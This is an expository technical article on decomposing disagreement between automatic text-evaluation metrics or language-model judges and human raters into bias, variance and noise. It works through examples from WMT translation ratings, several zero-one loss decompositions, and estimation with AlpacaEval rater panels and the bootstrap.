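# Bias, variance and noise in evaluation: when automatic scores are more reliable than human raters

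## What is being compared when an evaluator is checked against people?

Bias, variance and noise are three sources of disagreement between an automatic score for machine-written text and human ratings of the same text. Bias is systematic error in the automatic score, variance is inconsistency in that score, and noise is inconsistency in the human ratings. Researchers who build translation systems, summarisers and chatbots usually trust an automatic score to the extent that it agrees with human ratings, and they tend to attribute any disagreement to errors in the score, although the human ratings are sometimes at fault.

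The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people rate samples of each system's translations from 0 to 100. Among the German-to-English systems in 2020, OPPO averaged 84.6 and Tohoku averaged 81.5. Yet every automatic metric gave Tohoku the higher score, as Mathur, Wei and colleagues reported in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020). They hired professional linguists to rate the two systems again, and the linguists gave OPPO 81.0 and Tohoku 81.7.

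The second round is too weak to settle whether the metrics were right. The gap of 0.7 points is small. The two groups of raters also answered somewhat different questions, because the linguists compared each translation with the German original, while the first raters compared it with an English reference translation. Finally, Mathur and colleagues chose this pair because the scores from all the metrics conflicted with the human ratings, so it was a likely place to find human mistakes.

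### People, metrics and judges

People rate machine-written text because there is no single correct answer to check it against. A sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order, and Papineni (2002) concluded in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that there is no single gold standard to compare a translation with. The same holds for summaries and most of what a chatbot writes. Readers can still tell good text from bad, but slowly. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems every day.

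Their remedy was a text metric, a program that computes a score. BLEU counts the short runs of words, up to four words long, that a translation shares with one or more human reference translations, and it marks down translations that are too short. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BERTScore*, also compares the output with a reference, but it matches words by the numerical representations that a language model assigns to them in context, so that a synonym can count as a near match. In translation, metrics built on neural networks have since largely replaced word-counting ones such as BLEU, according to Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*

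A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to do the rater's job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to rate a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, explain its reasoning, and finish with a whole number from 1 to 10. A judge can work without a reference text, so it can be used for open-ended questions, where BLEU is of little help. "Evaluator" means any person, metric or judge that rates outputs.

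An evaluator can give a score or a pairwise verdict, meaning a choice of the better of two. Ranking twenty systems takes twenty average scores but 190 pairwise comparisons, and any two scores can be compared to produce a verdict. But scores may be too coarse to separate the two. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct values when scoring responses, and it gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. When asked directly which of two responses was better, with a tie allowed, the judge nearly always picked one.

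It also matters whether the rating concerns a single output or a whole system. An item-level rating covers one translation, summary or answer, while a system-level score is an average over many outputs that people use to decide which system to publish or deploy. Human ratings are far steadier at the system level, because averaging over hundreds of translations cancels most of the scatter in individual ratings. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found that repeated ratings of the same translation had a standard deviation of roughly 18 to 23 points on the 100-point scale. The WMT organisers therefore discard item-level comparisons in which the two ratings are within 25 points of each other.

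BLEU relies on the same cancellation of errors. If every reference reads "economy of East Asia", BLEU gives a lower score to the equally good "East Asian economy". Papineni and colleagues accepted this because the metric only needs to match human judgments when averaged over a large body of text. But averaging only removes errors that vary in direction from item to item. Suppose an evaluator adds 2 points to everything written in one system's style. If item scores scatter by 20 points, nobody would notice the extra 2 points on a single item, but the system's average would still be 2 points too high, which is enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

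### Three explanations for one disagreement

OPPO and Tohoku differed by 3.1 points in the original human averages, but the metrics ranked them in the opposite order. This could have happened in three ways.

The metrics may have been systematically wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a small example. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU always gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Metrics can misjudge whole systems in the same way. In the English-to-Czech part of the 2020 competition, the word-matching metrics placed a system called Online-B far above all its rivals, but people ranked it seventh. Every metric favoured Tohoku, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the metrics resemble one another and all of them scored the same sentences.

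Alternatively, the metrics may have fluctuated. BLEU always gives the same translations the same score, but the sentences in the test set are a sample, and another sample would have produced different scores. To measure this variation, Papineni and colleagues divided a 500-sentence test into 20 blocks of 25 sentences. Two of their translation systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090 over the blocks, with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.020. The two could easily have come out in the wrong order on a single block, but the difference over all 20 was statistically significant. Language-model judges can add further variation, because the same model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

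The remaining possibility is that the human averages varied by chance. Wei and Jia calculated that single ratings in the WMT evaluations of 2016 to 2019 had a standard deviation of 28 to 30 points. If the averages for OPPO and Tohoku each rested on 400 ratings, the standard error of one average, which is its typical distance from the average of unlimited ratings, would be about 1.5 points (29 divided by the square root of 400). The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 2 points, and OPPO's lead was one and a half times that. If the systems were equally good, one of them would still lead by at least this much in about 13 of every 100 repetitions. The organisers also publish scores that correct for some raters being harsher than others. On those scores the lead was smaller, at 0.220 against 0.179 standard deviations, and with 400 ratings per system the standard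 error of the difference would be about 0.07.

The usual check on an evaluator cannot show whether its disagreements with people come from human error, consistent evaluator error or random evaluator error. For language-model judges, a common check is percentage agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of items on which the judge's result equals the human one. Suppose an evaluator always picks the better of two outputs, but the people it is checked against chose wrongly on 20 of 100 pairs. It scores 80%. If the human labels are all correct, an evaluator that gets the same 20 pairs wrong on every run also scores 80%, and so, on average, does one that favors the right answer on every pair but answers wrongly one time in five. More human ratings would show that the first evaluator was right but would not help the other two. Taking the majority answer over several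 runs would improve the third, while the second would have to be corrected or replaced.

This ambiguity affects the results of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of the method. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. We cannot conclude from the 85% that GPT-4 was wrong 15% of the time, because experts who contradict each other on 19% of comparisons cannot all be right. Similarly, Proietti and colleagues found that recent translation metrics ranked level with human raters or above them, and asked whether a metric that outranks a person is the better evaluator or merely resembles the particular raters whose judgments served as the reference.

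### The true label

Saying that a human average fluctuates assumes that there is a value it fluctuates around. Wei and Jia take this value to be the expected human judgment, the average that an unlimited number of human ratings would approach. A system's true quality is then its expected rating over all the inputs it might receive, and the true label for a pair of systems is whichever has the higher true quality. For pairwise votes on individual outputs, the true label is the verdict most raters would give if we could ask an unlimited number of them. Nobody can observe the true label, so it has to be estimated from a finite set of ratings, and the estimate may favor the wrong system.

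This is a convention that makes the verdict of the chosen kind of rater, answering the chosen question, correct by definition, so changing the kind of rater or the question can change the true label. In one early edition of WMT, the organisers asked separately about a translation's grammar and how well it conveyed the meaning, and the systems ranked differently on the two questions. When the linguists judged OPPO and Tohoku, they may have been estimating the same true label as the first raters, with the two groups' estimates falling on opposite sides of it. Or they may have been estimating a different one, because they attended to different things and could see the German text. The published averages are consistent with either explanation.

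### Counting an error

A loss is a rule that measures how bad a mistake is by comparing a judge's answer with the true label. Squared loss suits scores. It is the square of the distance between the judge's score and the true score, so if a summary deserves a 5, a judge that gives it a 7 has a loss of 4, and one that gives it a 6 has a loss of 1. Zero-one loss suits verdicts, such as which of two systems is better. It is 1 if the judge names the worse system and 0 otherwise, however close the two are.

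The choice of loss can change which of two evaluators looks better. Suppose the true averages of two systems are 81 and 82. One evaluator scores them 84 and 82. Its squared losses are small, at 9 and 0, but it ranks the systems in the wrong order, so its zero-one loss is 1. Another evaluator scores them 61 and 62. Its squared loss is 400 on each system, but its zero-one loss is 0 because an error that shifts both scores equally does not change the difference between them.

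A loss function lets us define the three explanations, bias, variance and noise, as quantities. If we run an evaluator many times, on new samples of sentences or on the same one, its typical answer is called its main prediction. This is the mean of its answers under squared loss and the most frequent answer under zero-one loss. Bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the true label. Variance is the average loss of the evaluator's individual answers measured against its main prediction. Noise is the average loss of individual human labels measured against the true label. Researchers record the observed error, which is the rate at which the evaluator disagrees with the noisy labels they collected. This error combines bias, variance and noise in proportions that depend on the loss.

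Wei and Jia describe people as unbiased estimators with high variance, meaning that their ratings are right on average but inconsistent. They describe metrics as biased estimators with low variance, meaning that their scores are consistent but systematically off. The claim about people is true by definition if the true label is defined as the average of their ratings, though real raters may share a prejudice or disagree for good reasons. The claim about automatic evaluators is empirical, and examples are easy to find. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list, which added length but no information. Two of the judges they tried, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, each rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases. GPT-4 did so in two.

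A consistent but biased evaluator can identify the better system more often than an inconsistent one that is right on average. Suppose one system is truly 2 points better than another, and people rate each 100 times. With the spread of ratings seen at WMT, the difference between the two human averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so the human ratings would favour the worse system in roughly 31 of 100 repetitions. Suppose also that a metric, converted to the same scale, measures an average gap of only 1 point, with a standard error of half a point. Despite this bias, it would favour the worse system only about twice in 100 repetitions. If its bias were large enough that it measured an average gap of 1 point in favour of the worse system, it would be wrong 98 times in 100, and a larger test set would make it wrong even more often.

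## How does expected error split into bias, variance and noise?

Under squared loss, the expected disagreement between an evaluator and a human label is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Under zero-one loss, it still depends on all three but is not their simple sum, and on some items more noise or variance reduces the expected disagreement.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought this algebra to machine learning in 1992 to study programs that learn from examples. The variation they studied came from the training data, because the same program makes different predictions when trained on a different sample. Heskes (2025) observes in *Bias-variance decompositions* that the derivation depends only on the distribution of the predictions, not on where they came from, so a judge's answers over many runs, or a metric's scores over many samples of sentences, can replace the predictions.

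### Squared loss

Take a single item, say one translation. Let t be the rating of one person picked at random and y the score from one run of a judge. The true score y* is the mean of t over unlimited people, and the main prediction m is the mean of y over unlimited runs. The gap between one rating and one score is the sum of three smaller gaps:

t − y = (t − y*) + (y* − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus three cross terms, each twice the product of two different brackets. The expected squared disagreement is the average of this sum over people and runs, and every cross term averages to zero.

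Consider 2(t − y*)(y* − m). The second bracket is a fixed number, since neither the true score nor the main prediction changes from one person or run to the next. The first bracket averages to zero, because y* is the mean of t. The term 2(y* − m)(m − y) vanishes in the same way, because m is the mean of y. In 2(t − y*)(m − y) both brackets vary, so this one needs an extra assumption: the person and the judge must rate the item independently. The average of the product is then the product of the two averages, which is zero times zero. Writing E for the average over people and runs, what remains is

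E(t − y)² = E(t − y*)² + (y* − m)² + E(m − y)²

and the three terms on the right are the noise, the bias and the variance.

Suppose a translation has a true score of 70 and human ratings of it have a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge's scores for it average 66, with a standard deviation of 3. The noise is 20² = 400, the squared bias is 4² = 16 and the variance is 3² = 9, so the expected squared disagreement between the judge and one human label is 425. If a second person replaced the judge, the bias would be zero and the variance would be 400, so the expected squared disagreement would be 800. Against the true score, the judge's expected squared error is only 16 + 9 = 25, while one person's is 400. Measuring the judge against single human labels therefore overstates its expected squared error by a factor of 17.

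Some authors would call the 4-point shortfall the bias and the 16 the "squared bias". Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, consider "squared bias" a misnomer, because the square comes from the loss function and disappears when the loss changes. Defining bias as the loss of the main prediction avoids the problem.

The independence assumption can fail, for example if the judge's input includes the human rating, because its score will then tend to move with that rating. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the last cross term would average −2 × 0.5 × 20 × 3 = −60, and the expected disagreement would drop from 425 to 365 even though the judge's own error would still be 25. The scores need to be independent only on a given item. Over a whole test set, human and automatic scores should be correlated, since both should be higher for better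 translations.

For a test set, we compute the split for each item and then average the results. A judge that scores half the translations 4 points too low and the other half 4 points too high has an average squared bias of 16, even though its mean score over the whole set is correct.

### Why the sum fails for verdicts

Now suppose people and the judge choose between two outputs, A and B, and 70% of people choose A. The true label is A, and the noise is 0.3, the probability that one person's choice differs from it. The judge chooses A on 80% of its runs, so its main prediction is A, its bias is 0 and its variance is 0.2. Bias, variance and noise add up to 0.5, but the judge and a random person disagree only 38% of the time. The judge picks A and the person picks B in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and the judge picks B and the person picks A in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

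The missing 12 points come from the cases in which the judge and the person both depart from A. With only two options, they both choose B and so agree. This happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, and the simple sum counts each as two errors when there were none. Under squared loss, two departures in the same direction can also cancel, but departures in opposite directions widen the gap, and on average the two effects balance.

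Redefining bias and variance cannot make the sum equal the expected error if variance depends only on the evaluator and bias only on the main prediction and the true label. Suppose people are unanimous, so there is no noise. The judge that picks A on 80% of runs has an error of 0.2 if everyone prefers A and 0.8 if everyone prefers B. Its variance is the same in both cases, so its bias must be 0.6 higher in the second. For a judge that picks A on 90% of runs, the errors are 0.1 and 0.9, so the bias must be 0.8 higher. But both judges have the same main prediction, A, and the true labels are the same, so their bias should increase by the same amount.

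Heskes proved a much more general result: among continuous loss functions that are zero only when the two answers coincide, only a family called g-Bregman divergences lets expected error split cleanly into bias, variance and noise. The only symmetric members are squared distance and versions of it on a transformed scale. Absolute error, the plain distance between two scores, does not belong to the family.

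### The decomposition for two labels

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, used one set of definitions of bias, variance and noise for every loss function and worked out how the three combine in each case. He accepted that for some losses they would not simply add up to the expected error. A longer version, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, contains the proofs.

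His definitions rest on two central answers. The optimal prediction y* is the answer with the smallest expected loss against the human labels. Under both squared and zero-one loss, this is the true label. The main prediction m is the answer with the smallest average loss against the evaluator's own answers. This rule yields the familiar mean and most frequent answer for those two losses, and the median for absolute loss. The result need not be an answer the evaluator ever gives: under squared loss, a judge whose scores are 6, 6, 7 and 7 has a main prediction of 6.5. Noise, bias and variance are then the three losses already defined, and Domingos relates them by

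expected loss = c1 × noise + bias + c2 × variance

Under squared loss c1 and c2 are both 1. Under zero-one loss with two labels, c1 = 2P(y = y*) − 1, where P(y = y*) is the probability that the evaluator gives the true label on one run. The other multiplier, c2, is +1 on an unbiased item, meaning one where the main prediction is right, and −1 on a biased item, where it is wrong. (Wei and Jia write c0 and c1 for what Domingos calls c1 and c2.)

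The proof takes two steps. N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance on one item, and p is P(y = y*).

Begin by comparing the evaluator with the true label, leaving people aside. On an unbiased item, the evaluator is wrong exactly when it departs from its main prediction, which has probability V. On a biased item, it is wrong except when it departs from its main prediction, because with two labels a departure from the wrong one must land on the right one. The probability of an error is then 1 − V. A single expression covers both cases:

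1 − p = B + c2 × V

Now bring in the human label. When the evaluator gives the true label, it disagrees with a random person with probability N. When it gives the wrong label, it disagrees with everyone who gave the true one, so the probability is 1 − N. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

p × N + (1 − p) × (1 − N) = (2p − 1) × N + (1 − p)

Replacing the final 1 − p with B + c2 × V completes the proof. As with squared loss, the calculation assumes that the person and the evaluator answer independently on the item.

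The table applies the formula to two judges on an item where 70% of people choose A. One judge leans towards A and the other towards B, and they are equally consistent.

| | A-leaning judge (A on 80% of runs) | B-leaning judge (B on 80% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving the true label | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c1 × noise | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| c2 × variance | +0.2 | −0.2 |
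| Expected disagreement with one person | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The A-leaning judge disagrees with a random person in 38% of cases, as counted above. The B-leaning judge disagrees in 62%: it picks B while the person picks A in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases, and picks A while the person picks B in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Two random people disagree on this item in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. So the A-leaning judge disagrees with a person slightly less often than another person would. It also misses the true label less often, 20% of the time compared with 30% for a single person.

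Valentini and Dietterich (2000), in *Bias–variance analysis of Support Vector Machines*, reach the same result by asking three yes-or-no questions about each comparison. They ask whether the human label matches the true label, whether the main prediction matches the true label, and whether this run's answer matches the main prediction. With two labels, each "no" flips the verdict once, so the evaluator and the person disagree exactly when the number of "no" answers is odd. The probability of disagreement is N + V − 2NV on an unbiased item, which is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.38 for the A-leaning judge, and 1 minus that expression on a biased item. When noise and variance are both below 0.1, simply adding them overstates disagreement on unbiased items only slightly, by less than 0.02.

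The middle rows of the table generally do not show how much removing each source would reduce the error. If the A-leaning judge always picked A, its disagreement with people would fall from 0.38 to 0.30, a drop of only 0.08, although the variance row shows 0.2. This is because c1 itself depends on the evaluator's variance. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) gives the closed form c1 = (1 − 2B)(1 − 2V), so removing the variance also raises the weight on the noise, here from 0.6 to 1. According to Wei and Jia, only two hypothetical cases can be read off directly. Dropping the noise term leaves the evaluator's error against the true label, and dropping both the noise and variance terms leaves its error against the true label with an unlimited test set.

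### When inconsistency and noisy labels lower the error

The negative signs in the B-leaning judge's column reflect a real reduction in error. This judge's typical answer is wrong, so it is correct whenever it departs from that answer. If it always picked B, it would miss the true label every time and disagree with 70% of people. Because it picks A on 20% of its runs, those figures fall to 80% and 62%. A coin toss would lower both to 50%. This cannot happen under squared loss, because a score that varies around the wrong value moves away from the true value as well as towards it, and on average the squared error grows.

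Label noise helps the B-leaning judge too. If everyone preferred A, it would disagree with people 80% of the time. Because 30% of people choose B, some of its wrong answers match a human label, and its measured disagreement falls to 62%. The A-leaning judge loses by the same mechanism, going from 20% to 38%. In general, if e is an evaluator's error against the true label and D its expected disagreement with one human label, the second step of the proof rearranges to

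D − 0.5 = (1 − 2N) × (e − 0.5)

Noise therefore moves every evaluator's measured error towards 50%. With noise of 0.3 the multiplier is 0.4, so two evaluators whose true errors are 60 points apart appear to be 24 points apart.

This compression never reverses the order of two evaluators on a single item, but it can across a test set, because some items are more contested than others. Suppose that people are unanimous on 50 pairs of outputs and split 60 to 40 on another 50. Judge A consistently gets every unanimous pair right and 20 of the contested ones wrong, while judge B consistently gets 15 unanimous pairs wrong and every contested one right. Against the true labels, A has an error of 20% and B has 15%. Against single human labels, A has an expected error of 24%, because it disagrees with 60% of people on the 20 pairs it gets wrong and with 40% on the other 30 contested pairs. B has an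 expected error of 35%, from its 15 mistakes and 40% of the 50 contested pairs, so the ranking reverses. Mistakes on contested pairs do seem to matter less for many purposes, but that is a reason to weight the pairs openly rather than leave the weighting to label noise.

Averaging the formula over all the items gives

average loss = average of (c1 × noise) + average bias + average of ((1 − 2B) × variance)

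Average bias is the share of items on which the main prediction is wrong. Domingos calls the last term the net variance. It is the sum of the variances on unbiased items minus the sum on biased items, with the difference divided by the total number of items.

Net variance shows whether making an evaluator more consistent would reduce its error. If a judge departs from its main prediction on 20% of runs, on every item, and its main prediction is wrong on 2 items in 10, its variance is 0.2, but its net variance is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Its error against the true labels is 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32. Taking the majority answer over many runs would remove the net variance and reduce the error to 0.20. If the main prediction were wrong on 6 items in 10, the net variance would be −0.04, and taking the majority would raise the error from 0.56 to 0.60. Even a decent judge can have a subset of items,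 such as one language or one kind of question, on which most of its main predictions are wrong, and taking the majority would raise its error on those items.

In machine learning the offset is often large. Domingos measured it on 30 standard data sets for decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests. At any given tree depth, the variance on biased items typically cancelled a large fraction of the variance on unbiased ones. He had to assume that the labels contained no noise, because noise is very difficult to estimate on such data. James objects that this counts variation in the labels as bias. He estimated the noise in a data set on types of glass at 17%, and treating it as zero would have added about 17 percentage points to the error attributed to bias for every method he tried. Evaluators can avoid the assumption when several people have rated the same output.

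### More than two labels

Once a judge may also declare a tie, an evaluator that departs from a wrong main prediction can land on a different wrong answer, which does not lower the error. Domingos's formula still holds, but the multipliers change. On a biased item, c2 changes from −1 to minus the probability that the evaluator is right when it departs from its main prediction. The noise multiplier also changes, because an evaluator and a person who both miss the true label may now give different answers. It becomes p − (1 − p)q, where p is the probability that the evaluator gives the true label and q is the probability that the evaluator and a person give the same wrong answer when both miss the true label.

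An example from James, adapted here from three numbered classes to A, B and tie, shows how much this matters. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 40% choose B and 10% declare a tie. Two judges both answer B on 50% of their runs, but the first answers A on 40% and declares a tie on 10%, while the second answers A on 10% and declares a tie on 40%. Both have a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5. A judge that always answered B would disagree with people 60% of the time. The first judge disagrees with them 59% of the time, and the second 71%.

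In Domingos's formula, c2 is −0.8 for the judge that wavers towards A and −0.2 for the one that wavers towards a tie, so both variance terms are negative. This is correct when error is measured against the true label, because even the judge that wavers towards a tie picks A on 10% of its runs, while a judge that always answered B would never pick it. But the judge that wavers towards a tie disagrees with actual people 11 percentage points more often than the always-B judge would, because it sometimes replaces B, a popular wrong answer, with a tie, an unpopular one. That increase appears in the noise term, which is −0.19 for this judge and would have been −0.40 with no variance.

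Domingos concludes that, other things being equal, variance adds more to expected zero-one loss as the number of classes grows. This suggests that an evaluator's inconsistency should add more error when researchers require exact agreement on a ten-point scale than when they ask for a choice between two outputs.

### Other ways to divide the same error

Domingos's decomposition is one of several. Wood and colleagues note that the alternatives tend either to lose the simple sum or to have a variance that depends on the labels. The table shows how four of them divide the errors of the A-leaning and B-leaning judges from the earlier item. Every row adds up to the same totals, 0.38 and 0.62.

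| Definition | A-leaning judge: noise, bias, variance | B-leaning judge: noise, bias, variance |
|---|---|---|
| Domingos (with multipliers applied) | 0.18 + 0 + 0.20 | −0.18 + 1 − 0.20 |
| Kong and Dietterich | none + 0 + 0.38 | none + 1 − 0.38 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16 |
| James (effects) | 0.30 + 0 + 0.08 | 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.08 |

Kong and Dietterich (1995) made the earliest attempt, in *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*. Their definitions, spelled out in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, set bias to 1 if the error rate on an item is above one half and 0 otherwise, and variance to the error rate minus the bias. The two therefore always sum to the error rate, but variance can be negative. There is no noise term, so on this item the disagreement among people is counted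 in the judge's variance. With three labels, it can be counted in the bias. If people split 40%, 35% and 25%, a judge that always gives the most popular answer still disagrees with 60% of them, so its bias is 1.

In *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) wanted a decomposition in which variance is never negative. With two labels, their method is equivalent to the squared-loss derivation. If we code A as 1 and B as 0, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, which is the zero-one loss. The mean human label is 0.7 and the A-leaning judge's mean answer is 0.8. The bias is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

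This is consistent with the argument that a clean sum is impossible, because the main prediction is now a proportion, such as "0.8 of A", which no one could give as a verdict. Bias defined this way measures how closely the judge's proportions match those of people. A judge that always picked A would have a bias of 0.09, even though no evaluator can disagree with people less often on this item. A judge that picked A at random on 70% of its runs would have no bias, yet it would disagree with people 42% of the time, compared with 30% for the judge that always picked A. James and Domingos both regard this as a serious flaw, and their objection seems right for an evaluator whose job is to name the better output. Someone who wanted a judge to reproduce the spread of human opinion might prefer Kohavi and Wolpert's definition because it rewards matching proportions.

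James argues that the earlier researchers tried to use one number to measure both how much an evaluator's answers vary and how much that variation adds to the error. The two are equal under squared loss but not under zero-one loss. He therefore defines bias and variance as Domingos does and adds a second pair of quantities. The systematic effect is the change in expected disagreement when an evaluator always gives its main prediction instead of the true label. The variance effect is the further change when it gives its actual, varying answers instead of always giving its main prediction. The B-leaning judge would disagree with 70% of people if it always answered B and 30% if it always answered A, so the systematic effect is 0.40. Its inconsistency lowers the disagreement from 70% to 62%, so the variance effect is −0.08.

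These effects always add up for any symmetric loss, and they show how consistency would change the measured error. However, they depend on the labels, so the same judge has a different variance effect when different people supply them. James's scheme also requires tracking four numbers instead of two. In his experiments, the distinction between the effects and the bias and variance themselves was often minor. Across the data sets, the median correlation was 96.6% between bias and systematic effect and 81.1% between variance and variance effect. Zor and Windeatt (2021), in *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification*, found that the field still had no universally accepted definition and chose James's for their analysis.

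Wei and Jia applied Domingos's decomposition to text metrics, treating each pair of systems as an item and each new sample of outputs as a repeat. The bias term then equals the metric's error rate with noise-free labels and an unlimited test set, which they wanted to compare with human error. With James's effects, they would instead have measured how much the metric's bias increases its disagreement with noisy labels.

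The simple sum still holds if the judge reports probabilities and is scored with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the person chose. Heskes lists this loss among those that split this way. Suppose 70% of people choose A, and the judge reports a 90% chance of A on half its runs and 60% on the other half. The main prediction is the geometric mean of the two reports, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which gives 78.6% for A. The noise is 0.611, the bias 0.020 and the variance 0.067, which add up to the expected loss of 0.698. As with Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, the judge has no bias only if its main prediction matches the 70% of people who choose A. The split therefore measures calibration to human opinion, not how often the judge names the better output.

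## How are the three parts estimated from repeated ratings?

The decomposition assumes we know how an unlimited number of people, and unlimited runs of the evaluator, would rate each item. Real data sets have only a few ratings per item, or just one. Repeated ratings let us separate noise, variance and bias, but the typical answer in a few ratings often differs from the one unlimited ratings would give, and the resulting error can be as large as the bias we want to measure.

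### Repeating the ratings of each item

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a language-model judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. To choose a judge, its developers collected human comparisons of two answers to each of about 650 instructions, with four people per instruction. They then ran most of the candidate judges four times on the same pairs. Their procedure works like this:

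1. Collect four human verdicts and four judge verdicts on each item.
2. Find the most frequent human verdict and the most frequent judge verdict, breaking 2–2 ties at random.
3. Estimate bias as the share of items on which those two verdicts differ.
4. Set aside one judge verdict and check whether it differs from the majority of the other three. Do this for each of the four verdicts in turn and average over all items. The result is the leave-one-out error, which estimates variance.
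5. Repeat step 4 with the human verdicts to estimate noise.

The developers describe bias and variance as "agreement", but the published numbers are error rates. They list the bias of people as 0, which would mean total disagreement if the column measured agreement. They also list the result of step 5 as the variance of people, because they treat a person as one more evaluator. The four judge runs differ in the order of the two answers and in the model's random sampling, and varying something else would give different figures.

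Step 4 leaves out the verdict being tested because otherwise it would help form the majority it is compared with. Domingos's program *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000) includes it. The program counts how often each answer occurs, takes the most frequent as the main prediction, and reports the share of answers that differ from it as the variance. It breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered answer, which would matter if "1" meant the output shown first. Both choices matter with four repeats but make little difference with dozens.

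### Resampling the test set

When the item is a pair of systems, a true repeat would be a whole new evaluation, with new sentences and new ratings. Wei and Jia simulated these repeats with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the collected data as if they were the whole population. It draws new samples from them with replacement, so some sentences appear twice and others not at all. For each pair of systems, the procedure is:

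1. Draw a sample of the human judgments of each system, as large as the original set. Record which system has the higher average.
2. Draw a sample of outputs in the same way, compute the metric's score for each system, and record which system scores higher.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Wei and Jia ran 10,000 trials.
4. Take the more frequent human verdict as the true label and the metric's more frequent verdict as its main prediction.
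5. Bias is 1 if these two differ and 0 otherwise. Noise is the share of trials in which the human verdict departs from the true label, and variance is the share in which the metric departs from its main prediction.

The final figures are averages over all pairs of systems. Wei and Jia had 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarisers. The samples in steps 1 and 2 should be separate draws, because the formula assumes that human and metric verdicts vary independently.

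Suppose people favour system X in 9,000 of the 10,000 trials and the metric favours system Y in 9,500. The noise is then 0.1, the bias 1 and the variance 0.05, and Domingos's formula gives an expected disagreement of 0.86.

One rating per output is enough for this method, because the outputs serve as the repeats. But the bootstrap cannot correct a mistake in the original averages. If the wrong system has the higher average, it will also win most of the trials, and a metric that picks the right system will be marked as biased. A simple calculation, which is not Wei and Jia's, shows how much this can distort the noise estimate. If two systems are almost exactly equal, human verdicts are close to random and the true noise is about 50%, but the bootstrap estimate averages only 25%. If one system leads by two standard errors, the true noise is about 2% and the bootstrap estimate averages about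 7%. Wei and Jia had at least 1,312 human judgments of each translation system. Individual ratings scatter by about 29 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of at most 1.1 points, and the problem mostly affects pairs of systems within 2 or 3 points of each other.

The bootstrap also does not show why human averages fluctuate. Ratings of one system vary partly because people are inconsistent and partly because some of its translations are better than others. To separate the two causes, Wei and Jia took outputs that several people had rated, computed the variance of the ratings within each output, and pooled the results, giving more weight to outputs with more ratings. If the standard deviation is 29 points for single ratings and 20 for repeated ratings of the same output, the variance due to real differences in quality is 29² − 20² = 441, a standard deviation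 of 21 points. That part of the fluctuation would remain even if raters always agreed with each other.

### How panels of four distort the estimates

AlpacaEval's developers warn that their bias figure is probably too high, without saying by how much. The size of the error is easy to work out for a simple case. (The numbers that follow are new calculations, not AlpacaEval's results.)

Suppose there are two possible answers and each person independently picks the majority answer with probability 0.75, on every item. The true noise is 25%. A majority of three people is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844, so it is wrong 15.6% of the time. The fourth person disagrees with it either by being wrong when it is right or by being right when it is wrong:

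0.25 × 0.844 + 0.75 × 0.156 = 0.328

So the leave-one-out error is 32.8%, almost 8 points above the true noise.

The estimate of bias is affected more. A majority of four, with ties broken at random, is as accurate as a majority of three, so it is also wrong 15.6% of the time. A judge that named the true label on every run would therefore appear to have a bias of 15.6%. If a second panel of four people replaced the judge, the apparent bias would be 2 × 0.156 × 0.844 = 26.4%, because the two panels would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong.

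AlpacaEval lists human bias as zero, which is correct by definition if the true label is whatever most people would say. But the judge's figure includes the mistakes of a four-person panel and the human figure does not, so the two are not comparable. A judge with an apparent bias of 26% might be no more biased than another group of people. AlpacaEval's headline agreement figure avoids this problem because it compares both judges and individual people with the majority vote of three people.

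Adding items does not remove the apparent bias of 15.6%. Going from 650 items to 65,000 would reduce its standard error from about 1.4 points to 0.14, but the estimate would still centre on 15.6% instead of zero.

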